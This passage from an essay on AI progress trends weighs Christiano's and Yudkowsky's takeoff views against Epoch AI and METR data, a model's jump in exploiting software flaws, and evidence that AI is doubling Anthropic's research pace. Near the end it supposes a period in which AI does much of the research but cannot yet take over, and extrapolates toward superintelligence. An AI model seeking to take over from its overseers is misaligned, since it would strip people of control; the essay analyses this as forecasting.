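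The results since 2025 are close to what Christiano predicted for a crowded field, but the step in 2024 fits his prediction less well. He had said in 2021 that within a few years, an innovation worth as much as a fourfold increase in computing would greatly surprise him. The computing used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, or about threefold in nine months, and algorithms were improving too. Matching nine months of progress with computing alone would have taken more than a threefold increase, which is near his limit. But reasoning models also use more computing to answer each question, so some of the step came from higher spending.

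The size and date of the change depend on the baseline, as they did for Go and proteins. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the rate rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. That analysis went back to December 2021, although scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The later analysis starts with GPT-4, whose unusually high score makes progress over the next two years look slow.

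METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure, the "time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons had sped up by 40% in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* describes a larger change, from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, the pace roughly doubled. The article forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and reward takes up a large share of companies' computing and can no longer expand so quickly.

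### Seven months ahead in cybersecurity

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to start Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used it to secure their own software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately. For exploiting known flaws, it combined about fifteen tests into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored near the maximum on several older tests.

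Anthropic's own experiments also point to a real advance. Mythos Preview could often turn a software flaw into an attack that runs any code the attacker likes, which earlier models could rarely do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. The company AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer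 program that other AI tools had already checked.

AlphaGo raised the same problem, since better methods and greater spending arrived together. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos was not a break from the trend once one allows for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but added that being able to build larger models again was itself effectively a break. His allowance for size resembles the one Christiano made for AlphaGo's hardware.

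A seven-month lead over the trend in one skill is also weaker evidence of a jump than the same lead in general ability. A model that is on trend overall will be ahead in some skills and behind in others, and Anthropic had drawn attention to hacking because Mythos Preview was unusually good at it.

### When months matter as much as years

Christiano's ten years for AlphaGo Zero is about 17 times as long as Mythos Preview's seven months. But a month of progress is worth much more in a fast field. If an ability grows tenfold a year, as time horizons recently have, then seven months' growth multiplies it by

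10^(7/12) ≈ 3.8.

An ability that grows by 5% a year takes more than 27 years to increase that much, and it grows by only 63% in ten years.

The length of the record matters too. The trend in exploiting flaws was little more than a year old when Mythos Preview appeared, and the model was ahead of it by about half that time. AlphaGo Zero was ten years ahead of the trend in Go, about a third of the thirty-year record. A short record is less reliable, though, which is one reason Epoch AI's interval is so wide.

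How much a jump matters to people who have to prepare for it depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose software companies need a year to get ready for a new kind of attack, and the trend predicts the attack in exactly a year. If it arrives seven months early, they have five months to prepare, whether the earlier trend was fast or slow. Epoch AI expected wide access to models like Mythos to force companies to fix flaws much faster.

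The same reasoning can also support Christiano's view. If people have four years of visible warning of powerful AI, a seven-month surprise still leaves them more than three years. The surprise is serious only if the warning would have been short anyway, as Yudkowsky expects.

### Has the pace doubled again?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the result. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic had probably improved its models about as much in one year as it would have in two at its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

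*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

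A doubled pace is a change of slope, which differs from a jump because the lead over the old trend keeps growing. After a jump, progress continues at the old rate and the lead stays the same.

| Time since the change | Lead after a seven-month jump | Lead after the pace doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 7 months | 1 year |
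| 3 years | 7 months | 3 years |

In the first year, a few noisy results can fit either a single step or a change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step at Mythos and no change of pace, but he thinks its unreleased models rule that out. Epoch AI's public data also show no new change of pace. In mid-August 2026 the highest score was still Claude Fable 5's from June, and it was almost two months behind the trend line.

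AI Impacts' method could completely miss a change of slope. If the pace of progress doubled and a company set a new record every two months, each record would add only two months to the field's lead over the old trend. No single model would look like a jump, but after ten years the field would be ten years ahead of that trend.

Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debates, thinks the doubling implies a much larger effect on researchers. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument goes as follows:

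1. Progress comes from more training computing and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of the work done, so doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times as much work.
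3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the doubled pace, AI must help more and more, and Cotra guesses that it now multiplies researchers' work by about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. That agrees with Cotra's guess, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the result of the calculation would differ if experiments mattered more than researchers' work.

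In the 2021 dispute, Christiano expected a period in which AI would do much of the research but could not yet take over. If METR is right, that period has begun, in the most crowded part of AI and without a giant jump. This supports his account of how the period would start, but not necessarily his view of how long it would last. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, well within the range of two hours to a couple of years that Yudkowsky allowed for.

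Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz was surprised that it surprised anyone, because the companies had been saying much the same thing. He noted that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Even specialists who watched the graphs underestimated a gradual change, partly because the clearest evidence came from models only Anthropic could see.
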